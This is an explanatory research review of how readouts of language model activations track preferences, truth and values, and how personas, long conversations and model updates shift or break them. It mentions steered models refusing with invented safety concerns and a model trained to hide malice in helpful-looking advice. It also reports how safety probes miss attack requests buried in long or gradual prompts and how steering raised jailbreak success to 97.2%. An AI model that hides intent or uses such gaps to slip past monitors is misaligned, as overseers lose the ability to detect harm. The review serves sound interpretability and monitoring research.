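In their persona experiment, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. They supplied a reply that fulfilled each request and took the score at the end of that reply. With Gemma in its default Assistant persona, the harmful exchanges scored 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. The researchers then added a persona prompt describing "Damien Kross", a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting, before the request. With this prompt, the harmful exchanges scored 1.15 points higher than the harmless ones.

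Gemma's choices also changed under the evil prompt, so these numbers alone don't show that the readout had broken. Across the task pool, the utilities measured under that prompt correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's. The readout's scores correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. That correlation should have been slightly negative if the readout still reflected the Assistant's preferences, or about zero if it had stopped working. The reversal is therefore at least partly a correct reading of a changed preference, though a weak one, because a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between tasks.

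The difference in the text encoder's readout shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse, which suggests that the wording of the conversation does not fully explain Gemma's result. A control persona called Aura, an AI character that claims to have experiences, also reduced Gemma's difference without reversing it. However, an instruction to lie did reverse the encoder's scores for true and false statements, so a reversal alone does not prove that a score is evaluative.

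The evil persona clearly reversed the difference on harm only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied reply. It narrowed the difference without changing its sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. A monitor that read Gemma's scores at the end of the request would not have detected the reversal.

### Preference or compliance with the prompt

Another possible explanation for the persona result is that harmful tasks score higher because they comply with the evil prompt, which calls for harm. Some of the steering results look consistent with this. On open-ended questions, positive steering made the evil persona more evil, while the Assistant's evilness stayed at the bottom of the scale.

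Gilg and colleagues tested this by steering the evil persona's choices between one harmful and one harmless task. If the vector simply increased compliance with the persona prompt, the model should pick the harmful task whichever one they boosted. Instead, it picked the boosted task, even when that was the harmless one. The effect was almost as strong when the evil prompt came in an earlier turn and the model gave a one-word acknowledgement before the choice. These results rule out a general push towards obedience. They are weaker evidence against a narrower version of the rival reading, in which the vector marks a task as the one the prompt calls for, because adding that mark to the harmless task would also make the model pick it.

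Models that have a persona without being prompted for one provide better evidence against the narrower version. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained characters, such as a sarcastic one and a poetic one, into the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Gilg and colleagues fitted a readout on the ordinary Llama and applied it to eleven of these variants. The readout predicted every character's preferences better than the ordinary model's utilities did, at least when they chose the best layer for each character. One variant, trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, had preferences that correlated slightly negatively with the ordinary model's, but the readout's predictions still correlated positively with them.

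The test with conflicting preferences also suggests that the score does not measure compliance. A prompt that expresses love of maths and hatred of cheese does not determine how much the model should want a maths problem about cheese, yet the score followed the model's choices. When the researchers steered the default Assistant to either extreme on open-ended requests, it refused. Its refusals cited invented safety concerns at the negative end and dismissed the work as beneath it at the positive end. If the score measured compliance, steering in one direction should have made the model more obliging.

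Simple compliance therefore looks unlikely, but Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instruction following or on how much a task stands out in the context. A commenter on the earlier report had suggested a similar explanation, that the direction might mark the likely topic of the next part of the text.

### Limits of the preference score

Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to adopt seven personas and tested whether readouts fitted on one persona worked on the others. On average, a readout's predictions correlated at about 0.44 with the preferences of a persona it had not been trained on. For every pair, the readout predicted better than assuming the two personas had the same preferences. But among the six personas other than the Assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona used for training and only 0.43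 with those of the persona being scored. When a model changes persona, the score therefore mixes old and new preferences, and it may reflect the old ones more strongly.

A readout can stop working after a model update. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist that picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs, transfer between the Assistant and the sadist failed almost completely. The Assistant's readout correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a readout fitted on the sadist correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. Each readout worked well on the persona it was fitted on, at 0.94 and 0.71. The Llama characters show that changing the weights does not always break a readout, but Qwen is a different and much larger model, and its training on cruelty was more extreme, so the cause of the failure is unclear.

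Steering also failed on Qwen. At the usual strengths, it moved choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though the readout was slightly more accurate in Qwen. The test used only ten pairs of tasks, but there is still no good evidence that the preference vector influences Qwen's choices.

Even in Gemma, more than one direction predicts preferences. When the researchers removed the preference vector from the recorded activations and trained a new readout on the rest, it predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well. Its accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar topics, so the first direction is more general. A second direction still tracked preferences across personas about as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

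Gemma's choices do not appear to depend on the preference vector. When the researchers removed it while the model was running, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices, which is hard to explain and is a reason for some caution about the method. If the result holds, a model's preferences could change through other directions while this score stays level, so anyone using the score to look for drift would also need to measure choices from time to time.

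### Carry-over from earlier turns

Most of these tests use one short prompt. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, examined whether a good or bad internal state early in a session can affect a later choice. They built a "valence" direction by contrasting passages about states such as contentment and relief with passages about states such as distress and dread.

The model first wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again, adding the valence direction only on the turns about one zone. They then stopped adding it and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, so the conditions differed only in the stored results from processing it, which later tokens draw on through attention.

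In OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other, with stronger effects at higher doses. Random directions had much smaller effects. The pattern was robust in five of seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Gilg and colleagues had steered choices effectively in Gemma-3-27B.

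In normal use nobody adds such a direction, and the same text still produces the same stored results. But the experiment identifies a possible cause of drift that a transcript would not show. If a distressing conversation puts a model into a similar state, that state could affect a choice a dozen turns later, in addition to any effect of the words themselves.

The state seems to attach to the thing described. In all three models tested, steering passages about visits by a person called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. That looks more like a changed valuation of a zone than a general mood. Berg and Kaiser did not measure whether the effect extends to unrelated items, which would be necessary for it to change the score of a repeated discharge letter.

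They also followed the effect through OLMo's training. It was nearly absent in the base model and appeared mainly during direct preference optimization, although the base model already had the valence direction. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that the same kind of training raised value axis scores for preferred words.

### Trained and prompted values

The values a model expresses can come from its training or from an instruction. A hospital might rely on the concern for patients that a model acquired in post-training, or write "put the patient's wishes first" in the system prompt. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) examines whether trained and instructed values work the same way inside a model.

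The researchers used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, security and power, and 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots. A model answered each question once without a system prompt and once with a system prompt instructing it to hold a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the researchers used the difference in average activations between answers that expressed it and answers that didn't to get one direction for the trained value and another for the prompted one.

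The two directions for the same value partly overlapped, so the researchers removed the overlap to see what each contributes separately. For example, if each direction had two numbers instead of thousands, the trained one might be (3, 4) and the prompted one (5, 0). The part of the trained direction that lies along the prompted one would then be (3, 0), and subtracting it would leave (0, 4). The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the two original directions and the two with the overlap removed, and measured how much more strongly the model expressed the value, averaged over ten values and five languages.

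| Direction added | Change on a questionnaire (6-point scale) | Change in free-form answers (scored 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Trained, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap between the two directions, the prompted direction kept about three quarters of its effect on the questionnaire, and the trained direction kept about a quarter. In free-form answers, each kept about half. The evidence that prompting adds more of its own than training does therefore depends on the questionnaire, which is less like how people use an assistant than free-form answers are.

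The shared part seems to represent what the values mean. When the researchers mapped it for all ten values, related ones such as benevolence and universalism lay close together, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. The part specific to training was associated with more varied wording. The part specific to prompting was similar across all ten values and seemed to increase instruction-following in general. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along this part raised the success rate of prompts designed to extract harmful answers from 13.3% to 97.2% on one standard test set.

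A prompt that assigns a value also activates something that promotes obedience, so a score fitted on prompted answers could rise because the model is following instructions more closely. Gilg and colleagues fitted their main readout without any persona prompt, so this is less likely to affect their scores.

Han, Lim and colleagues used only opening questions in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, so they could not observe whether trained or prompted values fade. Trained values might last longer because they are stored in the weights, whereas an instruction may end up thousands of words back or disappear when software shortens the context, but the study provides no evidence for this. In their plain-language summary, they conclude only that training and prompting are not simple substitutes.

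Studies of personas give more direct evidence, though they measured behaviour rather than value scores. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that prompted personas weaken over long dialogues, and faster when the user is trying to get a task done. Maiya and colleagues found that trained characters held up better than prompted ones when a user told the model to stop playing the character, but this tested resistance to pressure, not stability over long dialogues.

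*Point of Order* (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned personas in long simulated meetings, using a measure of how recognisable each speaker was. Between early and late turns, this measure changed by 0.128 on average for prompted personas and by 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned version was steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons, but a lead at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight if the two were equally steady. Some of the fine-tuned speakers' drift was towards the trained persona: they often became more recognisable as the meeting went on, possibly because the growing transcript looked more like their training data.

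## How to measure drift and rule out a faulty readout

Suppose the hospital records a success score for every request its assistant handles, and the afternoon average is lower than the morning average. The afternoon's requests may have been different, the model may now evaluate the same requests differently, or the readout may no longer measure what it measured in the morning. We can't tell which happened from the log alone, because any of these could lower the average.

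### A test for each explanation

If a value score falls between morning and afternoon, the most likely explanation is that the requests were different. Anchor items can test this. If an anchor with the same supplied reply scores the same both times, the mix of requests explains the fall.

If the anchor's score falls too, the researcher can check whether the model's behaviour has also changed. For a preference score, the researcher can offer the model pairs of anchor items at both times and count its choices. For a success score, the researcher can have the model attempt a checkable task many times from each point and count the successes. The researcher should also record how often the model backtracks and its stated confidence, because a model could become more pessimistic without becoming worse at the task.

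To test the readout, the researcher fits a new one to activations and choices recorded late in the session, then compares how well the old and new ones predict choices on late items not used to fit either readout. If only the new readout predicts these choices, the old one is faulty. If the old one still predicts them, at least its ranking of the items is sound.

Another check is to score items that the session gives the model no reason to re-evaluate. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a readout for factual truth in Gemma-3-27B. During certain role-play conversations, the readout's scores for questions on the conversation's topic reversed, but it still separated true from false answers to general science questions. A broken readout would have failed on both. They also tried a method that finds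 a direction without labelled examples. In long conversations, it could not reliably identify the true answers even to general questions, as expected of a faulty readout.

A similar check could work for a preference score. Gilg and colleagues fitted their readout only to task choices, but in Gemma-3-27B it also separated true from false statements, with a Cohen's d of about 1.9. Fifty office tasks should not change how the model treats basic facts, so if that gap collapsed late in a session, the most likely explanation would be a faulty readout. Passing the check would be weaker evidence that the readout still works, because Lampinen and colleagues warn that a direction that tracks a concept in some contexts may not track it in others.

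A mismatch between score and behaviour does not prove that the readout is faulty either. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had users revise a preference several times in a dialogue and then asked the model for the current one. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old preference, a readout from its last layer still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. With shuffled labels, the figure was a few per cent. The readout had therefore found information that the model's answer did not reflect. A preference score could likewise stay level while the model's choices change, so the researcher needs the new readout and the check items as well as the choices.

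### A design with anchor items

A usable experiment might have thirty anchor items and a session of fifty unrelated prompts with replies written in advance. The researcher scores the anchors at six positions, once before the session and then after every ten prompts.

To score an anchor, the program should copy the session so far, add the anchor to the copy, record the score and discard the copy. This keeps the anchors out of the session itself, so the answer to one cannot influence the next. If they were added to the session, thirty anchors at six positions would add 180 requests to a session of fifty, and the model would see each anchor six times. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the same copying method to ask a model, after every turn, which item it has secretly picked.

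Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured how much a single question can disturb scores for mood-like states, such as wellbeing, in eight open models. Asking the model to rate how happy it was moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, relative to the score after the user's real next message. Asking about the length of its last reply moved them just as much. Running each anchor in its own copy keeps this disturbance out of the session, but the anchor still disturbs the copy, so comparisons between positions depend on the disturbance being about the same each time.

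*ContextEcho* (2026) applies an anchor design to text. It asks 23 models the same 25 questions at several points in long coding sessions, and introduces each question with the same sentence about setting the coding task aside. A Claude model grades the replies without information about where in the session they came from. Anyone who grades anchor replies for drift should also work without this information, because a grader who expects late replies to be worse may mark them down.

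The score also depends on where in the anchor the researcher reads it. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), single-token readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, while readings pooled over many tokens were steady. Gilg and colleagues read their preference score at one token, at the end of the request. A drift study that does the same could use several wordings of each anchor and average the scores.

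Several comparisons then help to identify the cause of any change:

- **Shuffled order.** If all sessions use one order, a change after prompt 30 could come from the amount of text so far or from prompt 30 itself, perhaps a complaint about a death on the ward. With twenty random orders, an effect of length stays at the same position, while an effect of the complaint moves with it.
- **Neutral text of equal length.** The researcher replaces the fifty exchanges with, for example, pages from a building manual, split into the same number of turns. If the anchors move just as much, the requests were not the cause. Guo and colleagues used such a control: GPT-4o and models with around 70 billion weights made errors after 64 revisions of a value, but answered every prompt of matched length without revisions correctly.
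- **Control directions.** Activations may shift along many directions during a session, so the researcher measures the same activations along random directions too. Directions built from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", are a fairer comparison, because activations vary much more along some directions than along others.
- **A text encoder.** A readout fitted to a separate text encoder receives the same words. If its scores drift as much as the model's, the wording of the context is enough to predict the drift. The model's evaluation may still have changed, but the score adds little to what the transcript already contains.

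The late readout can differ from the early one for reasons unrelated to drift. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, using ten open models with up to 7 billion weights. The study combined six wordings that suggest a test with six that suggest ordinary use. Two directions built from the same wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings around the same tasks, the cosine was only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Rewriting the fitting prompts for the late readout could therefore make it point in a very different direction even if the model had not changed.

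Everything except the position in the session should stay the same, including small choices that papers often omit, such as which layers to search and how to treat line breaks. Noël found that such choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the results, more than any other factor. The layer also matters for value scores. Jiang and colleagues found that value axes from before and after layer 13 of Qwen3-8B were nearly at right angles. It also helps to fit two readouts at the start, each on half of the items, because their disagreement indicates how much difference to expect without drift.

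A university group could run this experiment on an open model of moderate size, even with sessions of many thousands of tokens. Each condition needs 3,600 readings (30 anchors × 6 positions × 20 orders). Martorell and Bianchi ran about 290,000 replays and generations on two workstations, using an estimated 225 hours of GPU time for their whole project. Their conversations were short, so longer sessions would take more GPU time per reading.

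### The closest existing study

Two searches of preprints in December 2026 found no study that has done this with a success score or a preference score, though they may have missed one. Martorell and Bianchi come closest, with scores for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each score, they built a direction by contrasting replies that a model wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. Eight models with between 1 and 27 billion weights then each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user.

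The scores drifted in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Between the first and last turn, wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations on average, and impulsivity rose by 0.64. Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models drifted more. The models' own ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the internal scores fell, so asking the models would have given the wrong direction of drift. Much of the change seemed to come between the first and second turns. Without the first turn, the drift in focus was no longer statistically significant.

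Martorell and Bianchi also tested the readouts inside the conversations. At 100 randomly chosen turns per model, they had the model write its reply again under an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible." They removed the instruction and scored the new reply. The happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive version scored higher in all 32 combinations, significantly in 31. This is good evidence that the readouts still distinguished the two extremes. The test does not rule out a shift that affects both extremes equally, which would look like drift but leave the gap between them unchanged.

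The study also had no anchor items. Each turn's score came from a new reply about a new part of the topic, so the drift may partly reflect different inputs. Every conversation stayed on one subject, such as planning a move to another city, whereas the hospital assistant goes from a rota to a translation to a question about parking. The results make it plausible that internal scores can move within ten ordinary turns, but they do not measure drift in a value score.

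### Level and order

Suppose the hospital scores three anchor items at the start of a session and again at the end. The table shows two possible outcomes. The choice probabilities come from the formula in the previous section, assuming that the scores and utilities share a scale and that the formula's denominator is 1.

| | Start | End, if all scores fall | End, if the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
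| Translate a leaflet | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Draw up a rota | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answer a complaint | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Chance of choosing the leaflet over the rota | 69% | 69% | 31% |
| Items below an alarm threshold of 0.3 | Complaint | Rota, complaint | Complaint |

When all scores fall by 0.3, the model's choices stay the same, but the alarm for scores below 0.3 now also goes off for the rota. When the leaflet and the rota swap scores instead, the model's choice between them reverses, but the mean doesn't change and the alarm goes off for the same single item as before. A hospital that watched only the mean and the alarm would investigate the uniform fall and miss the swap, even though only the swap affects the model's behaviour.

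A drift study should therefore report the change in the mean, the rank correlation between early and late scores, and the spread of the scores. In this example, the rank correlation is 1 when all scores fall but keep their order, and 0.5 when the order changes. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, the spread after a rating question was typically a fifth of its usual size. If the gaps between the three anchors shrank that much, the chance of choosing the leaflet over the rota would drop from 69% to 54%, even though the order stayed the same.

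An equal fall is harmless only if the alternatives fall as well. Suppose the model can also decline a task, and the utility of declining stays at 0. The chance that it draws up the rota instead of declining then drops from 66% to 54%. The choice tests should therefore include declining as an option. The level of a success score matters more directly, because a model that estimates a lower chance of success may backtrack or hedge more.

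An equal fall can also have a trivial cause. Take the toy readout from the first section, with w = (2, −1, 2), and suppose that a long session adds the same small change, (−0.1, 0.1, 0), to the activations of every item. Each score then changes by

(2 × −0.1) + (−1 × 0.1) + (2 × 0) = −0.3.

The scores might fall only because the text is now long. In that case, neutral text of equal length would produce the same fall, and the researcher could subtract it. Length alone cannot change the order of the items in this way, because reordering requires the activations for different items to change by different amounts. A change in order is therefore stronger evidence that the model's evaluation has changed, but a faulty readout could also reorder the items, so the researcher still has to check the result against the model's choices.

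### Readouts on long inputs

The strongest evidence that readouts can fail on long inputs comes from safety monitoring. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built readouts that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These readouts don't measure value, but some have the same form as the value readouts described above.

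A linear readout averaged over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts. When the researchers hid attack requests inside whole code repositories, with prompts of up to about a million tokens, it missed 99.13%. It also missed 63.32% of attacks that emerged gradually over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations.

Averaging explains much of the failure on long prompts. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and the 900,000 tokens of code around it score −0.1 each, the whole prompt averages about −0.1. With a threshold of zero, the readout would miss the request. These error rates depend on thresholds chosen on short prompts, so they do not show whether the readout still ranked harmful long prompts above harmless ones.

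One remedy was to average over windows of ten tokens, weighted towards the most relevant ones, and use the highest average. This readout missed 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts, although it was not trained on any long prompts, but it still missed 26.25% of the gradual attacks. Another remedy was to train on long prompts. For a readout that learns which tokens to weight, this reduced the share of attacks missed in long prompts from 87.88% to 1.34%, but training took 22 times the resources.

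The maximum score tends to be higher in a longer text, which has more chances to contain a high value. One readout that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. In a drift study, the highest score so far can only rise as a session continues, which would look like drift even if every anchor kept its score.

For an anchor item, the simplest solution is to average activations over only the anchor's own tokens, which excludes the fifty earlier exchanges. Those exchanges still affect the activations at the anchor's tokens through attention, and a readout fitted to short prompts may be inaccurate there. Including some late positions in the training data could reduce that risk, and fifty routine exchanges would usually be far shorter than Kramár and colleagues' prompts.

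### Readouts across model versions

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a readout still works after the model's weights change. The study fitted readouts for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights. It then applied them unchanged to two later versions of each model, one trained for chat and one trained on a stronger model's worked reasoning.

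The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test set changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. Geometry explains part of this. If a direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a fixed readout should keep a share cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which is still 82% at 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, the readouts kept 88% to 98%, more than this calculation predicts. Directions built from irrelevant labels rotated by similar amounts in those models. Rotation is therefore poor evidence that a readout has failed, and testing the readout's accuracy is more informative.

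The alarm rate was less stable. At the default threshold of zero, the same readouts flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. As in the worked example, the ranking can stay intact while the number of alarms changes.

Thresholds also failed to carry over between sets of prompts within the same model. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one set caught only 19% to 34% in another. A hospital that sets its threshold using discharge letters could therefore get misleading alarms on complaints, even if the model hasn't been updated.

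These readouts detect harmful requests in short prompts, but nobody appears to have run the same test on a value score across a developer's routine updates. The results may not transfer, since the preference readout failed on the sadistic version of Qwen-3.5-122B, though ordinary updates are much less extreme.

Even when a readout transfers, a change in its score may not be harmful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a model fine-tuned on different proportions of harmful data. With 75% harmful data, a Qwen model's internal readings had moved most of the way to those of the fully harmful version, but the model still passed a behavioural test with reasoning switched on. The readings are sensitive, but the study concludes that they are not specific, so researchers have to compare the model with a matched version trained on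 harmless data to show that a change is harmful.

In the same study, two training runs that differed only in random seed could differ by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. A hospital that scores hundreds of anchors before and after an update could therefore measure a difference very precisely, even though the difference is partly due to chance in training.

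Comparisons between models also depend on how the researcher builds the readout. In Noël's study of four Qwen models, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.82 to +0.94, depending only on the wording used for ordinary prompts. After a model is updated, it is safer to build the readout with several wordings on each version and score all the anchors in fresh contexts. The researcher can then compare the anchors' order and the model's choices between versions, and set the threshold again.

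For closed models such as Claude, outsiders have to rely on text. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* compared the values that Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 expressed in 309,815 conversations. A Claude model labelled each conversation for the presence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then reduced the labels to four axes, including deference to caution and warmth to rigour. Real users do not send every model identical requests, so the study had no anchor items, and the researchers adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

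Opus 4.7 lay 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Opus 4.6 lay 0.09 towards deference, a gap of 0.33 that is small compared with the variation between conversations. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 is more cautious than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time (50% would mean no difference). Few users would notice that in a single exchange. But over thousands of conversations with patients, a hospital that switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could expect more unprompted warnings about risk. If it did not record the date of the switch, it might mistake them for drift.

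Claude's expressed values also varied with the language of the conversation. It leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian, so an anchor item should stay in one language.

The comparison has limits as a measure of drift. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, so a version could change in ways they miss. Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, produced the labels. All the conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, so they can be used to compare models but not to test whether any one model changed over time.

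## How a conversation shifts or reverses internal scores

Martorell and Bianchi measured an average drift of less than one standard deviation over ten turns, but a conversation can shift scores much more. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, some scores changed sign within a single conversation. These scores track factual truth rather than values, but the researchers computed them with the same kind of formula and followed them through whole conversations, so they are useful evidence of how far context can move scores read from activations.

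### How the truth score works

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B on yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question with either the true or the false answer filled in as its reply, and recorded the activations after that reply. They then fit a linear readout using logistic regression. Its score, called a logit, is positive for true answers and negative for false ones.

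The margin for each question is the true answer's logit minus the false answer's. Suppose the question is whether chakras show up on an X-ray. Before any conversation, the true answer "no" scores 2.0 and the false answer "yes" scores −1.0, so the margin is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3. After a long conversation about chakras, "no" scores −0.5 and "yes" scores 1.5, so the margin is −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 and the readout classifies the false answer as the true one.

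The margin stays the same when a change affects both answers equally. If both logits fell by 1, the margin would still be 3. This mattered because one of the conversations pushed the scores of all answers somewhat towards "false".

A readout fitted in this way may track which answer the model would give instead of which answer is true, since the two usually match in ordinary use. To separate them, the researchers told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. The prompt included two examples, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

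A readout fitted without this prompt also reversed, scoring false answers as true after a few turns. The same happened to an ethics readout fitted on moral questions. The researchers found both reversals in Qwen3-14B too, though with more noise.

For the later experiments, they therefore fitted the truth readout on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, keeping the true and false labels the same. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would misclassify the opposite-day examples.

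### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then tested this sturdier readout in two conversations. One was part of a published exchange in which a user questions a chatbot about its consciousness. The other was a role-play in which the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but the researchers replayed the finished scripts to it as if it had, and asked their questions at different points.

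In both conversations, the margins for questions on the topic became negative, while those for general factual questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers, measured by accuracy, changed in much the same way.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
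| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The identity questions lie between the two extremes. A model that has just called itself a god has some reason to answer them differently, and Gemma's accuracy on them fell by about 27 points after that conversation. It fell by only about 3 points after the consciousness conversation. The effect seems to depend on how closely a question relates to what the model has been saying.

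The reversal might have come from replaying another model's words to Gemma, so the researchers repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and changed the user's messages only where necessary. The margins reversed in a similar way. The choice of layer also made little difference, as long as the readout could separate true from false at all.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma's margins swung back and forth as it switched sides, so the effect can reverse within a turn or two. The researchers also added a single exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the model is being evaluated, and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The chakra margins then moved substantially back towards the truth but did not fully recover.

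Fiction had a much weaker effect. When the model wrote a science-fiction story at the user's request about a civilization inside the sun, the margins for related questions hardly changed. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. The effect apparently depended more on whether the model had made false statements as its own than on whether the context contained them.

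The size of the model seems to affect how much its scores change, too. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. The smallest model may have been worse at using the conversation.

The conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma answer "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made it answer chakra questions with "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, the direction still worked roughly as expected. Steering a model to correct a drifting score could therefore make the drift worse. Testing the steering in one long conversation would not rule out a reversal in another.

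### What this suggests about unrelated prompts

General facts kept their margins while the margins for the conversation's own topic reversed, which is encouraging for the hospital assistant. If value scores behave the same way, requests for a rota, a translation and parking information should leave the discharge letter's score roughly unchanged, because none of them is relevant to the letter's value.

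In the opposite-day test, scores for general facts did reverse, because the instruction applied to every question. This suggests that scores for general questions are not inherently stable, and that they stayed stable in the two conversations because nothing there called for a different answer. If a user tells the assistant early on to treat all paperwork as a waste of time, the score of every letter might shift for the rest of the session.

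Some evidence suggests that context can also change scores it has no bearing on. After the exchange in which Gemma criticized its earlier replies, its margins for general facts shrank, which the researchers had not expected. Its accuracy on those questions was still 94.8%, so checking only its answers would not have revealed the change. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), an earlier study of four models, also found that context irrelevant to whether a sentence is true had a sizeable effect on the sentence's truth score.

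Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, each on one subject. Their general questions also had clear answers, and the margin on such a question can shrink a great deal before the answer flips. How appealing a model finds a task may be much less settled, and Gilg and colleagues' preference scores changed after a single sentence such as "You hate cheese".

The closest test with a mixed run of prompts measured behaviour and activations but not value scores. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (*Old Habits Die Hard*, 2026) examined whether a model that refuses, flatters or gets a fact wrong in one turn is more likely to do the same in the next. They ran 100 conversations of 20 alternating user and model turns for each of three open models and six sets of questions.

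The measure of carry-over is the sum of two probabilities: the chance that a behaviour recurs after it has occurred, and the chance that it stays absent after it has been absent. If earlier turns make no difference, the sum is 1. For example, a model that refuses 80% of requests whatever came before has a sum of 0.8 + 0.2. On one set of requests that models ought to refuse, 90% of refusals were followed by another refusal and 67% of answers by another answer, so the sum was 1.57. The sum averaged 1.31 across all six sets and was lowest, at about 1.12, for wrong answers to factual questions.

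The size of this effect is hard to interpret because the researchers put similar questions next to each other. The model would probably refuse two requests for help with the same kind of crime even in separate conversations, which pushes the sum above 1 without one turn influencing the next.

The average activation for a refusal was 34 to 67 degrees from the average for an answer, while the averages for wrong and correct answers were 6 to 14 degrees apart. Across models and question sets, a larger angle tended to go with more carry-over (rank correlation 0.78).

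When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated, carry-over weakened and was no longer linked to the angle. They conclude that the influence of earlier turns depends on a coherent topic. The result also fits the simpler explanation that similar questions had caused much of the carry-over. Under either explanation, a run of unrelated requests would have less effect than a conversation on one theme, although the study doesn't show that it would have no effect.

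### Role-play or a change of belief

When Gemma's margin for a chakra question turns negative, Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model playing a role and its activations adapting to that role, rather than as the model coming to believe in chakras. The argument between two copies supports this interpretation, since a change of belief would be unlikely to reverse every time the speaker changed. The replayed scripts also support it, because they affected the margins even though Gemma had not written them. So do the stories, in which the pretence was explicit and the margins hardly moved.

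Either way, the change disappears when a new conversation starts. The two interpretations differ mainly in what should happen when the role ends but the conversation continues. If the change was only role-play, the score should return to its earlier value. In the chakras conversation it returned only part of the way, but one exchange of self-criticism may not have been enough to end the role.

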